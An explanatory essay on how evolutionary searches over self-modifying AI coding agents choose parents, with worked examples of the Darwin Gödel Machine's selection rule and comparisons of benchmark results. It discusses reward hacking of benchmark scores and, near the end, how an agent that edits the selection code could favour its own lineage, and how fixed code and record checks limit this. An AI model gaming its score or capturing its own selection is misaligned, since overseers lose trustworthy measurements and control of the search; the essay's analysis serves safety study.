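# Choosing parents by score in evolutionary search over AI agents, and the risk that the score is gamed

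## How an archive-based search over AI agents works

Archive-based search is a method for improving AI agents automatically, loosely modelled on biological evolution. An agent is a program that uses a language model (the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT or Claude) and tools such as a command line to carry out tasks like fixing a bug. The agent's code, prompts and tools form its scaffold, which determines what text reaches the model, which commands the model can run and what happens after a failed attempt. The search changes the scaffold but not the model.

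The search keeps a collection of agents called the archive. It draws one agent as a parent, and the parent writes a changed copy of its own code, called the child. The search then runs the child on a set of test tasks and records the share it solves as its fitness, which affects how often the child later serves as a parent. An agent and all its descendants form a lineage.

Most later work builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the system on two programming benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. The "Gödel Machine" part of its name comes from a much older proposal that did not use benchmarks.

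### From proof to benchmark

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself on one condition: it must first prove that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. It also holds a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. In Schmidhuber's standard example the utility is the expected sum of all future rewards:

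u(s, Env) = E_μ [ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ], summed over τ from the present to T

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, r(τ) the reward at time τ and T the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the expectation under a probability distribution μ over the environment's possible reactions. The proof searcher tries pairs of candidate rewrites and candidate proofs until it finds a proof that making the paired rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

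The condition is strict because "leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search, along with any better rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite that passes must therefore be better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber could show that such rewrites are globally optimal relative to the axioms and the available resources. But the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, either because no proof exists (Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements cannot be proved from the axioms) or because it runs out of time or memory.

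The proof requirement rules out practically every change to an agent built around a language model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that runs tests. A testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another, even though adding it seems like an obvious gain, and the effect depends on how the model was trained. Nobody has axioms for deriving how a large neural network will respond to a new tool. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no version of the idea was workable until capable language-model agents arrived. Even then, the DGM had to relax the proof requirement. It makes the change, runs the changed agent on a benchmark and looks at the score.

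Giving up proof also gives up the guarantee of global optimality. A search guided by observed scores can settle on an agent that no small change improves, even though far better agents exist, and Zhang and colleagues keep an archive mainly to reduce that risk. A Gödel machine proves something about the utility function itself (which may be badly chosen), whereas a benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designers want. The score is also noisy, so a lucky run on a few dozen tasks looks exactly like an improvement.

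### One iteration of the DGM

The archive begins with a single, deliberately simple agent that has a command line and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. In the main experiment, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), from late 2024, and its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and the text of an issue, and must edit the code so that it passes tests the agent never sees. The second benchmark, Polyglot, is cheaper and consists mostly of single-file exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust.

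Stripped down, the procedure is short:

```
archive = { (first agent, its score) }
repeat 80 times:
    parent = draw from archive (favour high scores and few children)
    child  = parent edits a copy of its own code
    score  = run child on benchmark tasks
    if child runs and can still edit code:
        add (child, score) to archive
```

The draw is random, and every agent with a score below 100% keeps some chance of selection.

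The next step is to diagnose one of the parent's failures. Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analysing its own evaluation logs, but in their implementation a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does this, because they found it better at reasoning than the alternatives of the time. A fixed prompt gives o1 the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the issue to be fixed, the parent's attempt, the hidden tests and the test results. The model has to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not tied to any particular project, and write it as a GitHub issue. Including the hidden tests is a risk, because a proposal could in principle carry the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues raise this risk themselves, and report that they read logs and modifications by hand and found no sign that this had happened.

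The parent then receives the write-up as an ordinary programming task on its own codebase. One such task produced an editor that replaces a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Another added a step in which the agent checks its fix before submitting it, and tries again if the fix is empty or changes only test files. These are modest changes of the kind a human developer of coding agents would also try.

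After the edit, the search runs the child on benchmark tasks and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit a codebase. The child does not have to beat its parent, though a lower score makes it less likely to become a parent itself. This rule screens out agents that could not continue the process. On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the children kept basic editing ability. The ancestors of the best agent in that run include two children, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents, so a rule requiring improvement at every step would have ended the lineage at iteration 4.

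The DGM can fairly be called "self-improving" only with the caveat that the agent cannot change several parts of the system. The language model's weights never change. The code that maintains the archive and chooses parents is not part of the agent's codebase, so no agent can edit it. Zhang and colleagues left it out because evolving it as well might need exponentially more computing. The diagnosis step is also handwritten. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor project with some of the same researchers, identifies that step as a bottleneck because the agent can get better at carrying out instructions for its own improvement, but a fixed procedure still writes them. The newer system makes that procedure editable.

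### What a score costs

Zhang and colleagues paid about $350 in language model fees to run an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. At that rate, testing 80 children on 200 tasks each would have cost roughly $93,000. They instead evaluated agents in stages and spent more on an agent only when it looked promising.

| Stage on SWE-bench | Total tasks | Which agents reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 10 | every child |
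| General estimate | 60 | children that can still edit code |
| Closer estimate | 200 | agents above 40% on the 60 tasks and among the top two in the archive |

Even so, one run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Evaluation on Polyglot with OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model was far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 tasks, and stopped at the stage of 50 additional tasks.

Because of staging, some fitness scores in an archive are more reliable than others. If we treat tasks as independent draws, the score of an agent that truly solves 40% of such tasks has a standard error of about 15 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6 on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. Two agents whose scores differ by five points after 60 tasks may well be equally capable. The tasks are also less varied than the benchmark's name suggests. The first 10 all come from Django, a web framework, and the next 50 are split evenly between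 Django and Sphinx, a documentation generator. Most agents in the archive therefore have SWE-bench fitness scores based on only two Python projects.

Running the DGM has since become much cheaper. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran it again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a different benchmark from the same family. A run took 810 task evaluations, about 43 hours and about $45. The search was smaller, with about 25 attempted self-modifications (0.58 an hour) against the original 80, but the cost per task evaluation also fell about a hundredfold, from nearly $6 to under 6 cents. The running time did not fall nearly as much, and Ren and colleagues still treat repeated evaluation as the main expense of this kind of search, which they call "evaluate-and-select".

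### What the DGM achieved in 2025

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the tasks in the table above. OpenHands, a human-designed system, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. It was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025. These scores reflect the language models of that time. In the rerun by Ren and colleagues, the starting agent solved 60.0% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks used there before any improvement, and the DGM raised that to 86.7%.

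On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not especially easy for it, but the gain was 24 points on those tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark. Picking the top scorer from many noisy scores will always produce some gap like this. Later evidence is mixed on the separate question of how far the DGM's gains carry over to other models and benchmarks.

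### Does it matter that the agent modifies itself?

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) proposed a research area of the same name (ADAS) and an algorithm called Meta Agent Search, an earlier search of a similar kind but without self-modification. A "meta agent" reads the archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea, implements it in code and checks twice that the design is novel. The search tests the new agent on validation questions, lets the meta agent repair errors up to five times, and adds the agent to the archive with its score. In one 25-iteration experiment on visual logic puzzles, GPT-4 wrote the agents and the weaker GPT-3.5 powered them. The designs improved, and some combined ideas from several earlier ones. The meta agent stayed the same throughout; it could borrow ideas from good agents in the archive, but those agents never wrote new ones.

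Zhang and colleagues reproduced this arrangement inside the DGM by having the original, unimproved agent do all the editing, while parents still came from a growing archive. The best agent from this setup reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full system.

Self-modification added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. But a fixed modifier working with an archive produced most of the gain without it, 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The SWE-bench comparison also uses only one run of each system, which is understandable at $22,000 a run. There is stronger evidence for the full system's result on Polyglot, where three DGM runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result was not a fluke.

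Tasks other than programming provide better support. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each version of their successor system five times on a task in which the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. The median test score was 0.710 with an editable modifier and 0.0 with a fixed one. These scores overstate the difference a little, because the starting agent scored zero only for failing to give its answers in the required format, and part of the early progress came from fixing that. In a second task, designing reward functions for a simulated robot, the medians were 0.372 with an editable modifier and 0.213 with a fixed one.

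### What the score has to stand for

The DGM's design depends on the assumption that a higher benchmark score means a better programmer, and that a better programmer is better at modifying its own code. Zhang and colleagues state that this assumption is key. They argue that modifying an agent's code is itself a programming task, so one number can measure both skills.

Whether getting better at a task makes an agent better at modifying itself depends on the domain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use the example of poetry: an agent that learns to write better poems has no particular reason to become better at editing its own source code. Within programming the link is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Agents in the full DGM produced working children 51.3% of the time, against 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing, as would be expected if the evolved agents had become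 better at modifying code. But self-modification alone does not explain the difference, because the rate was also 32.5% in a variant where agents modified themselves without an archive to go back to.

The link from score to programming skill can break in two ways, and anyone running such a search needs to keep them apart.

Reward hacking, which Zhang and colleagues call "objective hacking", means raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure, for instance by interfering with the scoring program. An agent's score can rise this way even if its skill has not changed.

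Overfitting means an improvement that is real on the tasks used for selection but does not carry over to others. The scores used to select an agent cannot reveal overfitting, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own selection grades. Detecting it requires testing the agent on tasks that were not used to select it.

Suppose a learner driver practises only on the streets around the test centre. She drives those streets well but may struggle in the next town, which is overfitting. Another learner bribes the examiner and drives no better anywhere, which is reward hacking. Both pass the test, and a search that chooses parents by score would likewise favour both kinds of agent equally if their scores were the same.

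## How much to favour high-scoring parents

A DGM run chooses a parent about 80 times, and testing each resulting child takes time and money. The rule for choosing parents sets the selection pressure, which is how strongly a high score raises an agent's chances of being chosen. If the pressure is weak, the search spends much of its budget modifying poor agents, but if it is strong, the search keeps modifying the same few leaders, some of which lead only because they got lucky in testing.

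### From a blind draw to always the best

Four made-up agents are enough to compare the options. A solves 20% of its tasks and has 5 working children. B solves 40% and has 1 child, C solves 50% and has 4, and D solves 30% and has none. The standard rules of evolutionary computing ignore the children and use only the scores, which gives these chances of becoming the next parent:

| Rule | A (20%) | B (40%) | C (50%) | D (30%) |
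|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Fitness-proportional | 14% | 29% | 36% | 21% |
| Rank | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Tournament of two | 6% | 31% | 44% | 19% |
| Always the best | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Uniform selection does not use the scores, so noise in them cannot affect which parents are chosen. But half of all children here would come from A and D, the two weakest agents. In a real run the waste probably grows, because most changes to a working program do not improve it and the archive fills with mediocre agents. Testing a child on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, so uniform selection is an expensive way to avoid the effects of noise.

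Fitness-proportional selection, also called roulette selection, sets an agent's chance of being chosen to its score divided by the sum of all scores. Luck has only a mild effect, since a good run that lifts an agent from 40% to 46% raises its weight by 15%. But how strongly the method favours high scorers depends on the general level of the scores. If all four agents improved by 50 points, C's chance would fall from 36% to 29%, although its lead would be unchanged. *Organon* (2026) describes a system for scientific discovery in which an agent may rewrite the search procedure during a run. In most runs the agent dropped fitness-proportional selection because the scores differed little relative to their size.

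Rescaling the scores fixes this but can favour high scorers too strongly. If the worst score becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, A is never chosen and C gets half the draws. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), on agents for machine learning engineering, reports that an earlier system, AIRA-Evo, sampled mainly by normalised fitness and tended to concentrate on candidates that were already strong. The revised rule also counts how far a candidate improved on its strongest parent and whether its method is new.

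Rank selection sorts the agents by score and weights them only by their place (from 1 to 4 in the table). A freak score of 90% then gets no more weight than a score of 51% would in the same place, which limits the damage from one wrong measurement. But an agent ahead by a single task gains as much as one ahead by thirty points, and noise produces small leads more often than large ones.

Tournament selection draws a few agents at random and takes the best of them. Larger groups favour high scorers more strongly. C wins 44% of the time in groups of two and 58% in groups of three. Tournament selection suits costly evaluation fairly well, since a search could run extra test tasks only on the contestants before comparing them.

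Greedy selection, which always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent, avoids wasting effort on weak parents if the scores are accurate and the best scorer also makes the best parent. But scores are often inaccurate. Suppose forty agents all truly solve 40% of tasks and the search tests each on 60. The luckiest should score about 54%, and a greedy search would then keep modifying that agent until a child beat a score that the agent would be unlikely to repeat. The DGM's staged testing helps because it gives the top agents 140 more tasks.

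Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Beneath the Surface*. They evolved agents with four methods, including Hyperagents, the successor to the DGM, and ran the starting and final agents eight times each on benchmarks of 89 and 97 tasks. The success rate of the same agent on the same tasks varied between passes with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.8 points. The largest average gain in any of the sixteen evolutionary runs was 6.6 points. A single step from parent to child will usually be smaller than that, so one test pass often cannot show whether the child is better.

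*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes one compromise between greedy and uniform selection, used in OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs. The search picks from the K best candidates with probability 1 − ε, and uniformly from everything it has ever tested with probability ε. With K = 1 and ε = 0.2, C would get 85% of the draws and the others 5% each. The occasional pick from the full set matters because the K best candidates may all be close relatives, and choosing among them then adds little variety.

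A search must also set the number of children per parent. With B tests in total, it can make N children from one parent in each of T rounds, where N × T = B. A larger N tries more changes to each parent but leaves fewer rounds, which limits how long a chain of improvements can be. If the parent was a poor choice, the search runs N tests before it can choose again, which favours a small N when each child takes a lot of time or compute.

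### The DGM's rule

Zhang and colleagues use a smooth function of the score and combine it with a penalty for parents that the search has already used:

```
s = 1 / (1 + exp(-10 × (score - 0.5)))
h = 1 / (1 + number of working children)
weight = s × h
probability = weight / sum of all weights
```

The rule leaves out agents with a perfect score because they have no failed tasks for the diagnosis step to work on. The design draws on Go-Explore, a 2019 algorithm for hard exploration problems that keeps an archive of places it has reached and goes back to them.

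The term s is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. It equals one half when the score is at the midpoint, here 0.5, and the factor of 10 sets its steepness. A 10-point gain in score increases s by a much larger factor on the lower half of the curve than at the top. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies s by 2.5, from 40% to 50% by 1.9, and from 80% to 90% by only 1.03.

Zhang and colleagues call h a novelty bonus. It measures how little the search has used an agent, regardless of whether the agent behaves differently from the rest. A first working child halves the weight, while a fifth lowers it by only a sixth. The four agents come out as follows:

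| Agent | Score | Working children | s | h | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.167 | 0.008 | 2% |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.134 | 37% |
| C | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 28% |
| D | 0.30 | 0 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 33% |

C has the best score, but B is the most likely parent, and D is also more likely than C. Around these scores, having a first child lowers an agent's weight as much as scoring about 8 points less would. If B produces one more working child, its weight drops to 0.090 and D becomes the most likely parent of the four.

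Over many draws, the child term narrows the gap between strong and weak agents. If the archive stopped growing, the number of children per agent would become roughly proportional to the square root of s, since each new child lowers an agent's chance of having another. C's s is more than ten times A's, so C would end up with about three times as many children. But the archive keeps growing, and every new agent arrives with the full bonus. A child that matches its parent's score starts with at least twice the parent's weight, so the draw favours recent agents.

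Changing one part of the rule at a time shows what each part does:

| Version of the rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2% | 37% | 28% | 33% |
| Steepness 20 instead of 10 | under 1% | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| No child term | 5% | 29% | 53% | 13% |
| Midpoint 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 3% | 36% | 21% | 39% |

Doubling the steepness makes C the most likely parent despite its four children, and a still steeper curve approaches greedy selection. At a steepness of zero, the score has no effect, and D would have a 54% chance of being chosen because it has no children. A steep curve also magnifies the effect of luck. An agent that scores 6 points too high, about one standard error on 60 tasks, gets up to 1.8 times its proper weight at a steepness of 10 and up to 3.3 times at 20.

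The midpoint determines how strongly the rule favours high-scoring parents. In the original SWE-bench run, scores rose from 20% to 50%, so the best agent had more than ten times the s of the first. On Polyglot, where scores ranged from 14% to 38%, the ratio was about nine. Agents built on newer language models start with much higher scores. In the rerun by Ren and colleagues, scores went from 60.0% to 86.7%, and a midpoint of 0.5 would give the best agent only 1.3 times the s of the first. The choice of parent would then depend almost entirely on the number of children each agent has. Anyone who reuses the published constants with a stronger model should check where the scores fall on the curve.

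Because the rule counts only working children, it treats an agent that has never been chosen as a parent the same as one that has tried several times to modify itself and broken something each time. D could be either. Nearly half the children in the SWE-bench run lost basic editing ability, so parents that produce only broken children are a practical concern, and only a low score can reduce their chances of being chosen.

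Drawing several parents at once can also select the same parent repeatedly. The DGM drew two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, with replacement and before any of the new children had counted against their parents. In the four-agent archive, two draws made this way would pick the same parent about a third of the time. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), which evolves agents that write machine-checked mathematical proofs, addresses this by counting children that are still waiting to be tested.

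### A test of greedy selection

Zhang and colleagues compared their rule with a variant called DGM Greedy, which always modifies the highest-scoring agent. They also ran a variant that keeps no archive and always modifies the latest working agent, whatever its score.

| Choice of parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
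| Highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Weighted draw (full DGM) | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Most of the improvement came from being able to go back to a good agent, since greedy selection achieved about two thirds of the full gain on both benchmarks. The weighted draw added 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that weaker agents can lead to better ones.

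That reading has a plausible mechanism. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored below their parents. A greedy search could not have followed this lineage, because an agent that scores below its parent cannot be the best in the archive. It might still have reached 50% by another route.

The scores in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. On Polyglot, 8 points on 50 tasks is a difference of four tasks, which is less than one standard error if the two results are independent. The gap on SWE-bench is larger, but 39.7% is not a whole number of tasks out of either 60 or 200, so it is unclear what sample it came from. Each greedy score also appears to come from a single run, and the result of a search like this depends heavily on which early changes happen to succeed.

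The only measure of variation between runs comes from the three Polyglot runs of the full DGM, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If all three used 50 tasks, their scores must have been 38%, 42% and 42%. The run in the table would then be the weakest of the three, and the table may understate the gap between the full DGM and greedy selection. The greedy result is 10.7 points below the full DGM's mean. If greedy runs vary as much as full runs, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.06, but they may well vary more because each depends on one leading agent at a time. Greedy selection is probably worse on Polyglot, but we don't know by how much. There is no measure of variation for SWE-bench.

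DGM Greedy imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). SICA also has the best agent so far write the next version, but it differs from DGM Greedy in two ways. It ranks agents by a utility that combines benchmark score, running time and cost in dollars, so a slightly weaker but much cheaper agent can be chosen. It also instructs the chosen agent to look through the archive of earlier agents and their results before proposing a change. A SICA agent can therefore reuse an idea from a branch that is no longer being selected, whereas a DGM parent works from a diagnosis of one of its own failures. Because of these differences, the weak result for DGM Greedy may not carry over to SICA.

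Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the top scorer makes the best parent. They took four pools of existing agents, used the same procedure to generate children from different parents in each pool, and compared the average improvement. The highest-scoring parent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four pools.

Arithmetic would explain part of this if improvement is measured from the parent's own score. A strong agent has fewer unsolved tasks left, and its recorded score is more likely to include some luck that its children do not inherit. The top scorer's children could then improve on it only modestly, on average, and still be the best in absolute terms. Even so, the result counts against greedy selection, which relies on present performance to predict future progress. Some systems instead estimate that progress from an agent's descendants.

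### A midpoint that moves with the archive

In Hyperagents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues keep the DGM's formula with a steepness of 10 but reset the midpoint at every iteration to the average of the three highest scores in the archive. Adding 10 points to every agent's score then changes nothing, because only the distance from the leaders matters. This avoids the weaker selection pressure that a fixed midpoint produces when all scores are high.

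In the four-agent archive, the three best scores average 0.40, which gives the last row of the earlier table. D becomes the most likely parent at 39%, and C falls to 21%. The moving midpoint applies less pressure than the original here, though it would apply more in an archive where every agent scored above 60%.

Other details also differ. Agents with perfect scores remain eligible, and the draw becomes uniform if all the weights are zero. For paper review (predicting conference decisions), the score comes from separate validation tasks that the agents do not receive as feedback, so an agent that has only memorised its training examples should gain no advantage in the draw. When a run covers several kinds of task, the rule uses the average score across them.

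*RSI-Opt* (2026), which evolves policies for agents that design training algorithms, adjusts the same formula by setting the midpoint at the archive's median score. Half the archive then lies at or above the midpoint, where the curve flattens, so the rule distinguishes less sharply between good agents and the very best. A single inflated score also has little effect on a median, but it can considerably raise an average of three.

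The Lean proof system drops the sigmoid and divides a difficulty-adjusted score by one plus the number of children. Applied to the unadjusted scores of the four-agent archive, this rule would give D 47% of the draws and C only 16%. A child penalty this strong needs a fairly steep score term to balance it.

*SePO* (2026), a system that evolves agents for writing prompts, uses a milder penalty for having children. An agent with four children keeps 53% of its full weight, compared with 20% under the DGM's rule. Weight also rises exponentially with score, at a rate that adapts to the spread of scores in the archive. Before the child penalty, the best agent gets about 4.5 times the weight of the worst, whether their scores are 10 points apart or 50. The ratio shrinks once all the scores in the archive are within 7.5 points of each other, which is sensible because differences that small may be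 mostly noise.

SePO also favours high scorers before it draws parents. It discards any child that scores below its parent by more than an allowance for noise, so that child never enters the archive. The draw in such a system can seem to give low scorers a good chance, even though the admission rule has already removed many of them.

### Letting the agents rewrite the rule

All these formulas contain hand-chosen constants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the system could develop its own selection rule. They started Hyperagents with random selection, made the selection code editable and ran it five times on paper review and robot reward design together. They also ran five searches with random selection throughout and five with the handcrafted rule. The starting agent averaged 0.030 on the test tasks.

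| Parent selection | Average test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handcrafted formula | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The methods rank in the expected order, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Five runs per method give little chance of detecting a difference. Even if one method won all five paired comparisons, the signed-rank test used here would give a p-value of 0.03 one-sided and 0.06 two-sided. Still, random selection, which used scores only to pick the final agent, made most of the progress that the handcrafted rule did. It also filled the archive with many low-scoring agents, which would matter more where each test is expensive.

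The agents' edits were surprisingly consistent. In every run, within the first few iterations, they replaced random selection with a version of Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options of uncertain value. It adds an exploration bonus to each agent's rescaled score:

```
bonus = exploration weight × sqrt( ln(total children + 1) / (agent's children + 1) )
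```

The bonus shrinks as an agent has more children and grows slowly as the rest of the archive has more, so an agent that hasn't been chosen for a while is eventually chosen again. UCB was almost certainly in the language model's training data, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe the result as recreating classic algorithms rather than inventing new ones. Later edits added random sampling with an adjustable temperature, and bonuses for diversity, recent agents and the best performers.

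The handcrafted rule still did better on average, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute to the complexity and sensitivity of the evolved rules. UCB, for example, can be sensitive to its exploration weight. In the four-agent archive, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, D has the highest total when the weight is 1, but C does when it is 0.5. Some runs also added a test for stagnation, which raised the exploration weight by 40% whenever the variance of the scores fell below 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the test could be triggered while the search was still making progress.

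Starting from random selection also means the experiment tests only whether the agents can discover a reasonable rule, not whether they could improve the handcrafted one. The second question is more useful to someone who already has the handcrafted rule.

An editable rule is attractive mainly because it can respond to what happens during a run. In *Organon*'s LayerNorm task, the agent first gave up to 1.75 times the usual weight to candidates that differed structurally from the best one. It then noticed that this bonus was using up attempts on families that had stopped improving, while the best candidate's lineage still made progress, so it replaced the bonus with a weight of 2.5 on the best candidate. In another task, the agent looked for parents with at least three children and no improvement among them, and asked for a fundamental rethink of those parents instead of another small change.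 A fixed formula can't do either of these things. The revisions were sensible, but these examples don't show that the revised rules found better solutions than a fixed rule would have.

The candidates in *Organon*'s runs appear to be solutions to a given problem, so the agent that edits the selection rule does not compete under it, as it does in Hyperagents. In the version of Hyperagents with an editable rule, the agent most recently added to the archive chooses the next parents at each iteration, however low its own score. The task score does not measure how well an agent makes that choice, so a good selection rule spreads only if its lineage also does well on the tasks or if the rule itself favours that lineage.

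A rule for choosing parents that favours its own lineage can spread even if it doesn't help the search. Suppose a child's edited code gives extra weight to agents like itself. It picks itself as a parent, its child inherits the code, and that child, as the newest agent, makes the next choice. This loop doesn't require a better score or any intention to take over the search. The bonus for recent agents that appeared in the evolved rules favours whichever agent is choosing, since that agent is always the newest. The bonus may also have a legitimate purpose, because recent agents often build on earlier gains, and nobody could tell which explanation is right from the formula alone.

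The fixed parts of the system limit the damage. Even in this experiment, the agents could not edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of iterations. A run still ends by choosing the agent with the best validation score (or training score, where no validation tasks exist), and the selection rule does not affect that choice. A lineage that gained control of the selection rule would waste the budget and crowd out alternatives, but it could not give itself a higher score.

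Captured selection is also hard to notice from the scores, because all of them may be genuine. The evidence is in the record of which agent chose which parents. Researchers can check for it by running each edited rule on a saved copy of the archive and comparing its choices with those of the handcrafted formula. They can also limit it by having fixed code make some of the draws. In *Organon*'s Cloudcast task, the search picked a parent uniformly at random on every third selection. If fixed code made such draws in Hyperagents, no edit could completely exclude a lineage. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept parent selection fixed in all their other experiments, partly for safety and partly to keep the runs comparable.

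## Keeping different kinds of agent in play

Always modifying the best agent so far can stall the search even if every score is accurate. Small changes may not improve that agent any further, while the route to a much better agent starts from one that scores worse today. An agent with a modest score that later has a better descendant is called a stepping stone. Nobody can tell in advance which agents will be stepping stones, so the search has to keep a variety of agents and sometimes choose parents from outside the leading group.

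### When the score points the wrong way

A problem is deceptive if rewarding progress towards the goal leads the search away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them. You have to push them together first, which seems to trap them further.

Their main experiment used a simulated robot that a small neural network steered through a maze. An ordinary evolutionary search scored each network by how close its robot was to the goal when time ran out. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one of them could outscore a robot partway along the correct route.

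Novelty search drops this score and rewards robots for finishing where few others have finished:

```
novelty(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours
```

Here x is the robot's final position. The neighbours come from the current generation and from an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. The most novel robots reproduce, and the search checks for the goal only to know when to stop. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze:

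| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random choice | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, guiding the search by closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. Novelty search also solved the medium maze about three times faster than the goal-guided search, averaging 18,274 evaluations against 56,334. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved another very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs, while a search guided by the objective never solved it.

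Novelty search does well here because robots stop earning reward for finishing in a dead end once several have done so, and because the walls limit how many new places they can reach. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's walls, robots could keep finding new places by wandering outside the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the ordinary search in 2.

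Coding agents can also change in ways that don't make them more useful, such as formatting their notes differently or opening files in a strange order, so practical systems combine novelty with the score. The score is probably less deceptive for coding agents than it was for the robots. Lehman and Stanley built the hard maze to be deceptive, and following the score there achieved nothing, whereas greedy selection gave the DGM about two thirds of its full gain.

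### Keeping every working agent

The simplest way to preserve stepping stones is to discard no agents. The DGM keeps every working agent, and when Zhang and colleagues removed its archive, the SWE-bench score fell from 50.0% to 23.0%.

Without an archive, a harmful edit stays in the only surviving agent, which must then make the next edit. At the reported rates, about 26 of the 80 children in the variant without an archive could still edit code, compared with 41 in the full DGM. The variant's run also cost about $10,000 instead of $22,000, probably in large part because testing stops after ten tasks for broken children.

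The 27-point gap overstates the value of variety. Greedy selection can return to the leader but never branches from a weaker agent, and it still closed 16.7 points of the gap. In these single runs, branching from other agents therefore accounts for at most 10.3 points.

The two drops in score in the best SWE-bench agent's lineage are more direct evidence that weaker agents matter, but the drops may be noise in the test. A child exactly as good as its parent has nearly an even chance of scoring lower. Keeping the two lower-scoring children was right whether they were weaker agents that led to better ones or good agents that scored low by chance.

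An archive also allows several attempts at the same idea. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of a finer-grained editing tool led to very different performance. If the first attempt fails, the search can go back to an earlier agent and try again.

The search may keep an agent but never choose it as a parent. An agent with a 0.5% chance of being chosen on each draw has about a one in three chance of becoming a parent at least once in 80 draws.

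### Discounting agents with many children

The DGM's penalty for having many children comes from *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), a method for solving video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of precise moves to reach the next reward. Earlier methods gave the player a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but the bonus ran out as those situations became familiar.

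This causes a problem that Ecoffet and colleagues call detachment. Suppose a player starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, drifts into the eastern one and finishes it. Half of the western maze remains unexplored, but the path to it no longer earns a bonus, so nothing draws the player back. Go-Explore avoids this by storing the places it has reached:

1. Shrink each screen image to 11 by 8 grey pixels, and treat screens that then look the same as one cell.
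2. Choose a stored cell, with more weight on promising ones, such as those that the search has rarely visited or that recently led to new cells.
3. Return to that cell without any random moves, then explore from there.
4. Store every new cell, and any better route to an old one.

Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods that used exploration bonuses.

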